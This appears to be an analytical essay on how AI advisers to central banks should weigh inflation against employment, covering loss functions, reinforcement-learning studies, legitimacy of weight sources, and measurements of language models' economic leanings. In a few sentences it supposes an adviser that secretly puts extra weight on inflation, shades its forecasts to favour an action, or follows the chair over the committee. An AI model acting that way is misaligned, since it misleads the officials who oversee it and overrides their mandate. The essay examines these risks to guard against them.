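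Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said the medium-term focus gave the bank "essential flexibility" during the price surge that followed the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB warns inflation set to become more volatile* (2025). The ECB still raised its rates by 4.5 percentage points between July 2022 and September 2023. But flexibility is safe only if the bank is right that a shock will pass. In June 2021, the Fed's leaders projected 2022 inflation between 1.6 and 2.5 percent, but it was 6.6 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

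In *A primer on optimal policy projections*, Dengler, Gerke and colleagues at Germany's Bundesbank use a forecast and an estimate of how interest rates affect the economy to calculate the path of rates that minimizes a loss function. The loss function included inflation, output and changes in the interest rate, with weights meant to capture the ECB's mandate. Starting from the official forecast of June 2023, the calculated path had higher rates in the initial quarters than markets expected.

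But weights can't fully capture a ranking. With any λ above zero, the bank will accept slightly too much inflation to protect jobs. Even at λ = 0.05, the best rise in the example is 4.7 points, which leaves inflation 0.3 points above target. A lawyer might object that the treaty doesn't allow this trade-off, but an economist might reply that the "medium term" allows something very similar. Dengler and colleagues treat the loss function, the forecast and the effects of policy as uncertain, and advise policymakers to use the results cautiously, as one input among many.

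The legal ranking of objectives may also matter less than it seems to. According to the Congressional Research Service, inflation averaged 1.7 percent in the eurozone from 2000 to 2020 and 4.2 percent from 2021 to 2025, compared with 2.1 and 4.5 percent in the United States over the same periods. These economies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mandate, but it does suggest that an adviser that took "primary" to mean a 5.7-point rise would have misunderstood how the ECB works.

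### A trained system needs the weights in advance

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, gets a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, used it to look for a better way of setting the Fed's policy rate. From American data for 1987 to 2007, they estimated how inflation and the output gap respond to interest rates and to each other. Then they let the program set rates in this simulated economy, in runs of up to 50 quarters, without showing it the equations. Its basic reward for each quarter was

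−0.5 × (inflation − 2)² − 0.5 × (output gap)²

The reward function Hinterlang and Tänzer used is the negative of a loss function. They had to choose both weights before training could begin, because their data could show how the economy had responded to interest rates but not how bad it is to miss a target.

The equal weights look neutral only because they apply to inflation and output rather than inflation and unemployment. Under Okun's law, a rule of thumb, an unemployment gap of 1 point goes with an output gap of about 2 points, and squaring turns the 2 into 4. Equal weights on inflation and output therefore imply a λ of about 4 on unemployment. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge in a footnote that equal weights on inflation and unemployment would have meant a weight of only 0.125 on the output gap. They kept 0.5 because earlier research had found that a similar weight improves welfare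 in a model economy.

Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, also tried to express the Fed's dual mandate as a reward. They gave inflation a weight of 1 and unemployment a weight of 0.5, and they call such choices "somewhat arbitrary". Their λ is therefore 0.5, about an eighth of the value implied by Hinterlang and Tänzer's reward. In the worked example, the interest rate rises by 1.2 points when λ = 0.5 and falls by 1.4 points when λ = 4, so two honest attempts to encode the same law would move it in opposite directions.

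Wang and colleagues also set an unemployment target of 4.5 percent. Their reward squares the gap from that target, so it penalizes unemployment below 4.5 percent as well as above it, including the American rate of 4.1 percent in August 2026. The FOMC, however, says in its own statement that employment may sometimes run above estimates of its maximum without necessarily threatening price stability.

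Details that look purely technical can also change the priorities. To help training, Hinterlang and Tänzer added a large extra penalty whenever inflation or output was more than 2 points from its target, so a miss of 2.1 points counted more than ten times as much as a miss of 1.9. If the example had a similar penalty for unemployment, the hawkish adviser with λ = 0.25 would stop at a rise of 2 points instead of 2.5, to keep the unemployment gap from going past 2. A policymaker who asked only about the main weights would not find out about this penalty.

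The paper treats the zero lower limit on interest rates differently. Hinterlang and Tänzer built the program to turn any negative rate into zero. This suits legal constraints better than a penalty does, because a program that only loses points for breaking a rule will break it whenever the gain exceeds the penalty.

In a replay of 1987 to 2007, the trained policies beat the rates the Fed actually set, and the best of them cut the loss by more than 43 percent. But Hinterlang and Tänzer assumed the loss function used for scoring, and a Fed with a different λ could have scored badly while achieving exactly what it wanted. The replay also assumes that people would have behaved the same way under a different policy, a weakness Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge. They found that their simpler, linear policies also performed well in 11 other models of the economy.

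Policymakers cannot learn everything about how an AI adviser will behave from its written reward. Flak (2025), in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, rewarded a program for keeping inflation near its goal, output near its potential and interest rates steady. The program beat standard rules by 10 to 50 percent, depending on the setting. It also tended to keep interest rates higher than a well-known Taylor rule would, and output slightly below its potential. Flak suggests this may be a kind of insurance against sudden inflation. That might be worthwhile, but a committee with a mandate for *maximum* employment would want to know that its adviser tended to hold output below potential.

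Language models have no line of code that contains λ. Their recommendations may still imply one, and researchers have begun to measure it.

### Whether the Fed's goals conflict at all

All this matters less if the goals don't conflict. Warsh denies that they do, saying in August 2026 that achieving both over the medium term "is not an either/or proposition".

The FOMC's statement of its goals, which the Committee reaffirmed in January 2026, before Warsh became chairman, is less categorical. It calls the objectives "generally complementary", but adds that when they are not, the Committee follows a "balanced approach" that considers how far each goal is from being met and how long each might take to reach. The statement gives no weights. It is still the Committee's agreed position, so an adviser to the whole Committee should not disregard the possibility of conflict because the chairman doubts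 it.

The best argument against Warsh is that a *supply shock*, an event that makes goods more expensive to produce, can bring the Fed's goals into conflict. When oil prices jump, firms raise their prices and also cut output and jobs. As Dengler and colleagues explain, a central bank can't then stabilise both inflation and economic activity. The Fed has recently faced such shocks from tariffs and the war with Iran. Up to May 2026 it treated the resulting price rises as one-offs that didn't require higher interest rates. According to the Congressional Research Service, this reduced the chance of a recession but delayed the return to 2 percent inflation.

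The argument for Warsh's view is that interest rates can't permanently change how many people have jobs, which most economists believe. In the worked example, the effect of the policy rate on unemployment would eventually fall from 0.5 to zero. The unemployment part of the loss would then be the same whatever the bank did, so λ would no longer affect the choice of rate, and hawks and doves would both recommend closing the inflation gap.

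American history partly supports this argument. From the early 1990s until 2021, core inflation stayed near 2 percent, and every decade had long periods of low unemployment. But the Fed had first restored price stability in the early 1980s by fighting inflation regardless of high unemployment, accompanied by a deep recession. In the Fed's own economic model, high interest rates can keep employment below its maximum for several years. The two goals may be compatible by the end of that time, but people who lose their jobs in the first year are still harmed.

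Much of the dispute is therefore about the words "over the medium term". Warsh could accept that a supply shock creates a painful choice for a year or two, and his critics could accept that the choice disappears in the long run, but they would still disagree about how much those first years count. The Committee needs forecasts for both the next twelve months and three years ahead, because the goals will look opposed if an adviser shows only the first and compatible if it shows only the second.

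Warsh's view also suited the economy he was describing. He considered the 4.1 percent unemployment rate consistent with full employment, so only inflation was off target. If the unemployment gap in the worked example is zero instead of 1, the best change becomes 1.02 / (0.18 + 0.5λ). All three advisers then recommend a rise, of 3.3 points at λ = 0.25, 1.5 at λ = 1 and 0.9 at λ = 2. Their agreement on direction makes the conflict easy to miss, but the most hawkish adviser recommends a rise almost four times as large as the most dovish one does.

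French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, sees the mandate very differently from Warsh. In the committee's *Chairman Hill Reintroduces Bill to Focus Federal Reserve Solely on Curbing Inflation*, he complained that the Fed has been "stretched between competing objectives". His *Price Stability Act of 2026*, which had passed the committee stage by June 2026, would remove maximum employment from the mandate.

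Giving the Fed a single mandate to control inflation might affect interest rates less than either side expects. The Congressional Research Service notes that a central bank that targets only inflation still has to watch the job market, because employment helps to predict inflation. It also thinks the Fed could have been just as slow to raise rates in 2021 under a single mandate, since its main mistake was believing that inflation would soon pass. The change would be fundamental for an AI adviser, however, because one trained with a positive weight on employment (λ above zero) would keep accepting higher inflation in exchange for more jobs after Congress removed the employment mandate.

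## Whose weights an adviser should use

An adviser that ranks interest-rate decisions needs a value for λ, the weight on employment relative to inflation. It could look for one in the text of the statute, the wishes of the current legislature, the views of the committee's majority or its chair, or public opinion, or it could default to whatever priorities the developer's training has left in the model. Each of these sources would mislead it in some realistic case.

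### Where each source goes wrong

The statute is the most authoritative source of weights, but it usually gives no numbers. Svensson (2003), in *The Inflation Forecast and the Loss Function*, pointed out that Swedish law named only "price stability", and even with this single objective the central bank had to choose both the price index and the target. An adviser that claims to read precise weights from such a law has made them up. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculate good paths for interest rates when the effects of policy are uncertain. They give inflation and the output gap equal weight to mirror the Fed's dual mandate, but the Federal Reserve Act does not call for equal weights. For the ECB they would shift the weights towards inflation, but the treaty doesn't specify how far.

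Legislators' wishes are not law until the legislature enacts them. An adviser that set λ to zero when the bill to remove the Fed's employment goal left its House committee would have applied a law that Congress had not passed. Following the mood of legislators would also defeat the purpose of an independent central bank.

A committee's majority has the legal power to set the rate, which gives it a strong claim to set the weights. Svensson proposes that members vote on λ and adopt the median, the middle value when their answers are put in order. He proposes settling the economy's potential output the same way. But Claussen and Roisland observe that committee members often disagree about such inputs and usually vote on the policy itself. The two procedures can give different answers. This can happen in the earlier worked example, where inflation is 1.7 points too high, if three members disagree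 about both the unemployment gap and λ.

| Member | λ | Estimated unemployment gap | Preferred change in the policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 | Rise of 2.5 points |
| B | 1 | 0 | Rise of 1.5 points |
| C | 2 | 1 | Cut of 0.8 points |

If the three members vote on the rate, the median is a rise of 1.5 points. If they vote on the inputs, the median λ is 1 and the median gap is 1, which together imply almost no change. An adviser that used the majority's view on every input would recommend holding the rate, although two of the three members want a large rise.

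The chair speaks for the committee in public but has only one vote. An adviser that took its weights from the chair might have changed its advice when Warsh took over in May 2026, even though the law had not changed.

The developer has no authority over the mandate, yet its influence is the hardest to keep out. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a person who delegates decisions to a model cannot specify her preferences in advance for every case it will meet. The model's own leanings then fill the gaps. Those leanings may not be stable, since the same study found that models' preferences varied with how the options were presented. If the developer updated the model between two meetings, the advice could shift towards jobs or towards low inflation without any official deciding that it should.

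### Rogoff's case against copying the public

Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can gain, by its own standards, from appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. An adviser that surveyed households about inflation and unemployment and used their average weight could therefore leave the public worse off, despite the method's democratic appeal.

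The argument depends on what people expect. Suppose a central bank wants higher output than the economy can sustain. It has a reason to create surprise inflation, because firms produce more when prices rise faster than the wages they have already agreed to pay. But workers understand this, so they expect the inflation and demand higher wages in advance. The economy ends up with more inflation and no extra output.

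A simplified version fits in two lines. Let π be inflation above its target, πᵉ the level people expect, *y* the output gap, *s* a supply shock and *k* the amount by which the bank wants output to exceed capacity. Then

*y* = π − πᵉ + *s*

and the bank, taking expectations as fixed, minimizes π² + λ(*y* − *k*)². It does best where π + λ(*y* − *k*) = 0. On average people's expectations are right and the shocks cancel out, so *y* averages zero and inflation averages λ*k* above target. A lower λ reduces that excess. It also makes the bank do less to cushion shocks, because a shock of *s* changes output by *s* / (1 + λ).

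The table assumes that society's λ is 1, *k* is 2 and shocks raise or lower output by 2 points. The last column shows each banker's score under society's weights.

| Central banker's λ | Average inflation above target | Fall in output after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

A banker who gives output a little weight does better than one who ignores it, and the banker who shares the public's priorities does worst. Similarly, Rogoff found that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, though employment then varies too much when supply shocks are large.

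All this depends on *k* being above zero. Svensson says there is general agreement that inflation-targeting central banks do not normally aim for more output than the economy can sustain. If he is right, the temptation disappears, and society's own weight becomes the best one in the example. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, defend Rogoff with a different model, in which wage-setters learn something about a supply shock before they sign contracts. In that model, a conservative banker can still help, even if the government also sets an inflation target. But Rogoff (2021) later blamed central banks' dogmatism about inflation targets for leaving them too little flexibility in unusual events.

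Whichever side is right, Rogoff's argument does not justify an AI adviser becoming more hawkish on its own. A conservative banker lowers average inflation because wage-setters know the banker's priorities and expect less inflation. An adviser that secretly put more weight on inflation would make employment less stable and, at first, would not change anyone's expectations. If a government had deliberately appointed conservative officials, an adviser that used the average weight the public puts on inflation would work against that choice.

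### The argument for neutrality

Perhaps the adviser should not choose among these sources at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. Value choices about public policy belong to the people whom the law authorizes to make them.
2. The weights on a mandate's objectives are value choices.
3. So an adviser, which has no such authority, should take the weights as given.

Kitagawa and Martinalli take this position by assuming that the weights are known and describe the policymaker's preferences. Their own application shows how hard the position is to maintain, because they had to supply the numerical weights themselves.

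The first premise is widely accepted, though people disagree about whom the law authorizes. Charles Goodhart, an economist who had served on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, worried that even the committee might exceed its authority by adopting a formal loss function, and spoke of a possible "democratic deficit". Svensson replied that the committee was entitled to interpret its instructions, and that publishing the function would give the Chancellor, the finance minister who had issued those instructions, a chance to object. If appointed officials have to defend their right to choose λ, a software company has a much weaker claim to choose it.

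Some economists would question the second premise, because they calculate weights from models of household welfare. In a simple model by the economist Michael Woodford, the weight on output should be only 4.8 percent of the weight on inflation, according to Naked Capitalism (2018), which also described work that puts the figure much higher. An adviser can't simply estimate λ as a fact about the economy, because the estimates depend heavily on the model, and every such model has to add up the losses of different people. Data can't settle how much one worker's lost job should count against slightly higher prices for a thousand shoppers. The second premise therefore holds, though welfare models can show members what a given λ would mean for households.

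The argument's weak point is its unstated assumption that the rest of an adviser's work involves no value choices. Taking the weights as given makes the adviser neutral only if that assumption is true.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on facts and values

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that no scientist could meet that condition. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. We would demand much more evidence for the first claim, for ethical reasons.

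Central bank staff face the same problem when they write that a rise in energy prices "will pass". Suppose they are 75 percent sure. A dove might be willing to hold off on raising interest rates if the chance were 60 percent, while a hawk might insist on 90. By writing "will pass", the staff have used the dove's standard, which gives more weight to jobs, without saying so.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, would have the adviser simply report the 75 percent. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, because they cannot know what people will use them for. In his example, a physician deciding whether to inoculate a child with a batch of polio vaccine needs a different degree of confidence from a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, is bound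 to serve one of them badly. If the scientist instead gives them the probability that it is free of live virus, each can decide. In the same way, a hawk and a dove can both use the adviser's 75 percent.

Rudner anticipated this answer. He wrote that to state that the probability is 75 percent is to accept the hypothesis that it is 75 percent, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that real science looks quite different from his account, since physics textbooks state their laws without attaching probabilities.

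The practical difficulties are worse for an adviser. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revived Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, arguing that they have to make value judgements for pragmatic reasons. Some of those reasons are easy to see in a central bank. A briefing contains hundreds of factual claims and would be unreadable if every one carried a probability. The adviser also has to stop checking its estimates at some point, and it can always widen "75 percent" to "between 50 and 90 percent", which is safer but less useful.

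Still, Jeffrey's advice solves much of the problem. An adviser can attach probabilities to the few claims that could change a member's vote and state the rest without them. To find those claims, it has to test the range of weights that members might hold. The method reduces the adviser's influence over values, but the adviser must know something about the members' values to use it.

### When nobody has stated the weights

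A neutral adviser also needs someone to give it the weights, and committees rarely do. The FOMC promises a "balanced approach" but gives no numbers. Goodhart thought a committee might be unable to agree on a formula, that the formula's coefficients would be somewhat arbitrary, and that members' views would shift as circumstances and the membership changed. He also feared members would come to see the calculation as a black box that only a few specialists understood.

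Svensson considered the difficulty exaggerated. Staff could help members find their own λ by asking them to rank a few possible outcomes. Suppose a member prefers outcome P, with inflation 1.7 points too high and unemployment 1 point too high, to outcome Q, where the gaps are 0.9 and 2.3. Under the quadratic loss function, that means

1.7² + λ × 1² < 0.9² + λ × 2.3²

and so λ is above about 0.5. If the member also prefers P to a third outcome with gaps of 1.9 and 0.6, λ must be below about 1.1. Two answers have narrowed it to a fairly small range. A member who finds this too abstract could say how quickly inflation should return to target, because Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, showed that the weight on output determines how fast a central bank should bring its inflation forecast back.

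An AI system could easily put such questions to every member before each meeting. A member might accept more unemployment when asked about "slower hiring" than when asked about "lost jobs", so the system should ask both ways and report any contradiction. It should also keep the members' answers separate, since an average could describe a position that none of them holds.

This suggests a division of labour in which the law rules out some weights, committee members choose their own within those limits, and the adviser works out what each choice implies. If members decline to choose, the adviser should show results for several weights and state that nobody has chosen among them.

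### One answer, a menu, or an answer with its weight

Advice based on the worked example could take three forms. The adviser could simply recommend a rise of 1.2 points. It could list options for members with different values of λ, with a rise of 2.5 points at 0.25, no change at 1 and a cut of 0.8 points at 2. Or it could recommend the rise of 1.2 points, disclose that this assumes a λ of 0.5, and add that no rise is justified once λ exceeds about 1.

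A bare recommendation is quick to read, and it is acceptable if the committee has voted on a λ and the adviser uses it. Otherwise it fits what the political scientist Roger Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he describes the issue advocate as an expert who openly tries to narrow the choices, often to a single one. A stealth advocate does this while appearing only to report the science. A language model's advice can have the same effect even if the model has no such intent.

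The menu corresponds to Pielke's *honest broker*, who clarifies or widens the options so that others can choose. He compares the role to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without recommending where they should. A travel website also ranks the flights it lists, much as an adviser puts the options on a menu in some order, though Pielke may not have had this similarity in mind.

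The choice of weights for a menu can affect a committee's decision even if every entry is correct. The menu above used weights of 0.25, 1 and 2, so its middle option was to leave the rate alone. With weights of 0.05, 0.25 and 1, the same forecast and formula give options of a 4.7-point rise, a 2.5-point rise and almost no change. Members who distrust extremes would choose no change from the first menu and a very large rise, 2.5 points, from the second.

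The order of the options and the choice of default matter too. When American employers began enrolling new staff in retirement plans automatically, participation rose from 49 to 86 percent, even though staff could still opt out, according to a study that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites. Software designers commonly use the same effect on purpose. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering few options, listing the likeliest first, sometimes selecting it in advance, and learning from what users pick. This works well for an app that suggests restaurants, but in a rate briefing it would put the expected decision at the top, and after a year of dovish votes the hawkish options might move down the list or disappear from it.

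*Mecha-nudges for Machines* also cites experiments suggesting that AI agents are more susceptible than people to such features. A member who asked a second AI system to summarize the menu could therefore get a more slanted version. Sensible precautions are to fix the range of weights before anyone sees the results, vary the order, and let members enter their own λ.

Pielke thinks that honest brokering is very hard for one individual and works best in a committee, because everyone has biases and few people know everything relevant. This is a reason not to rely on one model to list the options. A central bank could ask economists with different outlooks, or several differently trained models, to each propose options before anyone rules any out. Some critics object to the honest broker's role itself. A review in American Scientist associates it with "guided democracy", in which experts inform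 decision-makers of the options open to them.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom preferred what he called a thoughtful partisan. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* explains that this kind of analyst admits that analysis always serves some interests over others, but tries to help solve the common problem without narrowing the choice. A recommendation that discloses its weight comes close to this, because members can see what they would have to believe to accept it. From the switching point, a member with a λ of 1.5 can see that a different option fits their weight better.

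Disclosing the weight λ works only if the adviser's values are confined to it. *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objects to the philosopher Heather Douglas's view that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they judge evidence. It argues that this approach could let a scientist who favours an action read the evidence in a way that supports it. An adviser could do the same by disclosing a moderate λ and shading its inflation forecast upwards. Rudner was right that some judgements about the consequences of error are unavoidable, which is a reason to list the important ones beside λ.

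The best default for a divided committee that has not agreed on a weight is probably a menu of options that shows the weights at which the preferred option changes. A recommendation with a disclosed weight suits urgent decisions, or members who want a definite proposal to argue with.

### Advisers with several principals

Economists have long studied agents who serve more than one principal. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, note that government agencies formally answer to lawmakers, but courts, the media and interest groups also influence them. In their model, each principal offers the agent a payment that depends on what the agent does. If every offer reflects what each action is worth to the principal, the result is efficient, meaning that neither the agent nor any principal could gain without another of them losing. An efficient result can still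 be bad for the principals. For example, lobbies competing for government transfers can end up in a prisoners' dilemma in which the government captures all the gains, and they would have done better to agree beforehand not to lobby.

People can influence an AI adviser through its instructions and the ratings used in its training, rather than through payments. If a bank's research department rated a thousand of the adviser's answers and the governors rated ten, it would mostly learn to give answers the researchers liked. The lesson from the lobbying model is that the principals should agree on the rules, including whose ratings count and who may change the instructions, before anyone starts competing for influence.

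Ratings also raise a problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom identified in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When a job has several tasks, rewarding the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others. They cite the worry that teachers paid by test scores will neglect curiosity and creative thinking. When the other tasks are hard enough to measure, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus. For an AI adviser, forecast accuracy is much easier to score than the fairness of a menu of options. A bank that chose or trained its adviser on forecast scores alone could get excellent forecasts and carelessly drawn menus. Software doesn't get tired, so the analogy with human effort is loose, but training does favour whatever the score rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, which is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, carries over fairly well. A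 bank could train one system hard on forecasts and have people judge the options that a second system drafts.

The principals may also misreport what they want. In an *assistance game*, a machine acts for a person whose goals it has to learn, partly from the person's behaviour. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to several people in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* and warned that strategic behaviour could complicate the learning. Suppose an adviser averages three members' weights of 0.25, 1 and 2, gets about 1.1, and advises doing almost nothing. If the dove claims a λ of 5 instead of 2, the average rises to about 2.1 and the advice becomes a cut of 0.9 points. With Svensson's median, the exaggeration doesn't change the advice, because the middle weight is still 1.

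The median works here because the weights lie on a single line. With more complicated choices, Gibbard's theorem applies. Roughly, any rule for choosing among three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate or sometimes rewards people for misstating their preferences. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a way to avoid this problem in a setting where people first act for themselves and the machine then helps. Misleading the machine means acting against one's own interests, which can deter people from doing it. Recorded votes carry a similar deterrent that a questionnaire about λ lacks, though votes also reflect members' forecasts.

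*Pluralistic alignment* is the study of how AI should serve people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three approaches, which match choices already discussed. A model with *Overton pluralism* presents the whole range of reasonable answers, like a menu. A model with *steerable pluralism* faithfully adopts a perspective assigned to it, such as a λ of 0.5. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives answers that match the spread of views in a population, so it would copy the public, and Rogoff's objection would apply. Offering a menu requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge may be hard, though a central bank's statute would at least exclude some of them.

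The literature also supports letting institutions choose the principal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to state whose judgements define success, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that institutions must determine whose interests are authoritative when goals conflict. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. If the chair asked, a submissive adviser would switch to the chair's weights, whereas a corrigible one would use them only for the chair's own analysis and leave the Committee's briefing as the Committee had agreed it.

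A bank that assigns a weight still has to check whether the adviser uses it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one of the areas it tested, models that differed widely in how well they followed an organization's decision process gave similarly accurate answers. The same could easily happen with rate advice, since an adviser with a λ of 0.25 and one with a λ of 2 would both recommend a cut in an ordinary recession. The test cases need to include supply shocks, where the two should disagree.

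## What leanings language models bring to policy trade-offs

To find out whether an adviser uses its assigned weight, a central bank needs to know how the adviser behaves without one. Researchers can show a model many possible outcomes, record which ones it approves, and infer its priorities from those choices.

### A central banker with no mandate

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a *conjoint experiment*, a method from political science in which respondents judge many packages whose features vary independently, so that the researcher can separate the effect of each feature. In one prompt, the model was the central bank governor of "Country X", about to vote on an interest-rate proposal. It received staff forecasts for seven outcomes and was told to reply with only a score from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

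Each outcome had two possible values, which made 128 combinations. Chupilkin also wrote scenarios about fiscal stimulus, trade, taxation and regulation, bringing the total to 640 combinations, and ran each combination 100 times on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows how much each outcome changed the average score in two of the five scenarios, according to the paper's first version (July 2025).

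| Outcome | Values compared | Rate decision | Fiscal stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial risk | Bank stress more likely, against a stable system | −18.1 | −12.9 |
| Unemployment | Higher, against about 5 percent | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution up, against down | −15.9 | −11.5 |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient up 2 points, against down 2 | −14.0 | −12.5 |
| Inflation | 5 percent, against about 2 | −12.9 | −5.9 |
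| Public debt | 90 percent of GDP, against below 60 | −9.6 | −9.0 |
| Growth | 2 points above the baseline, against 0.5 | −0.5 | +2.2 |

Inflation had only the fifth-largest effect, even though the model was playing a central banker. Pollution and inequality both lowered the score more than 5 percent inflation did, although the Federal Reserve Act mentions neither. Inflation did count more than twice as much in the rate decision as in the stimulus package, though. The prompt never stated a mandate, so the scores show how the model weighs outcomes when nobody has told it its objectives. A model with clear instructions might behave differently.

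Chupilkin repeated the stimulus scenario, though not the rate decision, on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Unemployment had the largest effect in all five models. Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent, but the size of unemployment's effect relative to inflation's varied widely. High unemployment lowered Gemini's score about twice as much as high inflation did. For Sonnet, the ratio was about 17, and inflation's effect was small enough to be due to chance. A finance ministry that switched between Gemini and Sonnet could get quite different advice on a stimulus that risked inflation.

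In the July 2025 version of Chupilkin's paper, growth mattered least. In the December 2025 revision, Chupilkin reports that most models strongly favour high growth, low unemployment and low inequality over low inflation and low public debt. The later result is the better one to use, because the earlier one may have come from the wording. Both growth forecasts were good news, since even the "lower" one was half a point above the baseline. In monetary policy, Chupilkin still finds strong preferences for low unemployment and low inequality.

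### Why approval points are not weights

Dividing the 17.5-point penalty for unemployment by the 12.9-point penalty for inflation gives about 1.4, but this may not be the model's λ because the two penalties may cover changes of different sizes. The inflation penalty is for 3 extra percentage points of inflation, or 4.3 per percentage point. The unemployment penalty is 5.8 per percentage point if the bad outcome is 3 percentage points worse than the good one, but only 3.5 if it is 5 percentage points worse. If the gap in unemployment is wide enough, a model that puts more weight on inflation could appear to put more weight on unemployment.

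The loss function also squares each miss. Suppose a model's score falls in proportion to the loss, and the targets are 2 percent inflation and 5 percent unemployment. If the bad unemployment rate is *u* points above target, then

λ = (17.5 / *u*²) / (12.9 / 3²)

This gives a λ of about 1.4 if *u* is 3, and about 0.5 if *u* is 5. In the earlier worked example, the best policy would be a cut of 0.4 points in the first case and a rise of about 1.3 points in the second. The calculation is impossible for environmental harm because the forecasts gave only the direction of the change in emissions.

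An experiment with only two values per outcome also can't show whether a model's response is linear. When Chupilkin varied the numbers for the revision, scores moved in sensible directions but not in straight lines. One pattern was *loss aversion*, in which a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. No single λ can describe a model with this pattern, because it might rate 5 percent unemployment worse after a year at 4 percent than after a year at 6 percent, even though the two cases are equivalent under the mandate.

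### Newer models and other tests

Chupilkin's five models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) used a different method to test 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model judged 885 propositions on which panels of leading academic economists had already voted. The answers of 13 models were closer to the views of market-oriented economists than to those of economists who favour intervention. This seems to contradict the title of Chupilkin's paper, *Left Leaning Models*.

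Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Chupilkin's prompts stated the consequences of a policy and asked whether to adopt it, while many of the panel's propositions concern what the consequences would be. A model could agree with market-oriented economists that rent control reduces the supply of housing and still give a very low score to a forecast of high unemployment. The same distinction makes it hard to tell from a vote whether a policymaker is a hawk or simply expects higher inflation.

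Gürdal and Torul also found that the models' short answers hid some of their leanings. The models chose "strongly agree" only 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent for the economists, but the models' explanations showed more conviction and a clearer ideological lean than their answers did. An official who read only an adviser's answers would therefore think it more neutral than it was. The models also agreed least with the economists on questions that divided the economists themselves, which are often the questions where a committee most needs help.

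Broader political tests mostly find that language models lean left. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that most chatbots produce left-leaning text, though to varying degrees. It also found that base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots, made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, but the skew was generally milder. This suggests that the lean begins with the text a model learns from and that later training strengthens it. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the recommendations as left or right, so the results partly depend on how it separates left from right.

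The lean may be weaker on economic questions. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) tested models' preferences between socialist and capitalist viewpoints and found that most leaned only slightly to one side. The exceptions were Qwen and GLM, both developed in China, which strongly favoured the socialist view. A central bank that wants a second opinion might do better to choose a model from a different country. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used forced choices to measure how models value 150 American policy proposals and found that current models value them similarly. Agreement among five models may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent advisers.

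A model's beliefs about the economy can also look like priorities. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, had OpenAI models answer a Bank of England survey in the role of British households. When the prompt gave no economic data, the models' estimates of current inflation rose by about 3 percentage points with each later year of release. The later models' training data probably included the 2022 price surge, although estimates also rose with release date among models with the same stated training cut-off.

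An adviser to a central bank would have the actual figures, so its errors should be much smaller, but even a small error matters. In the worked example, an adviser with a λ of 1 recommends almost no change. If it overestimates inflation by one point, it recommends a rise of 0.9 points, and anyone inferring its λ from that advice would get about 0.6. The adviser would look hawkish even though its priorities were exactly what the committee had asked for.

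### Simulated committees

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates whole meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee with twelve AI agents that run on GPT-4o. Each agent plays a named member and receives the economic data available before the meeting, along with a description based on that member's biography, speeches and past leanings. The agents form private views, discuss the economy, and then state the rates they favour. The simulated chair proposes a rate and the others vote on it. If a majority dissents, the simulation adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

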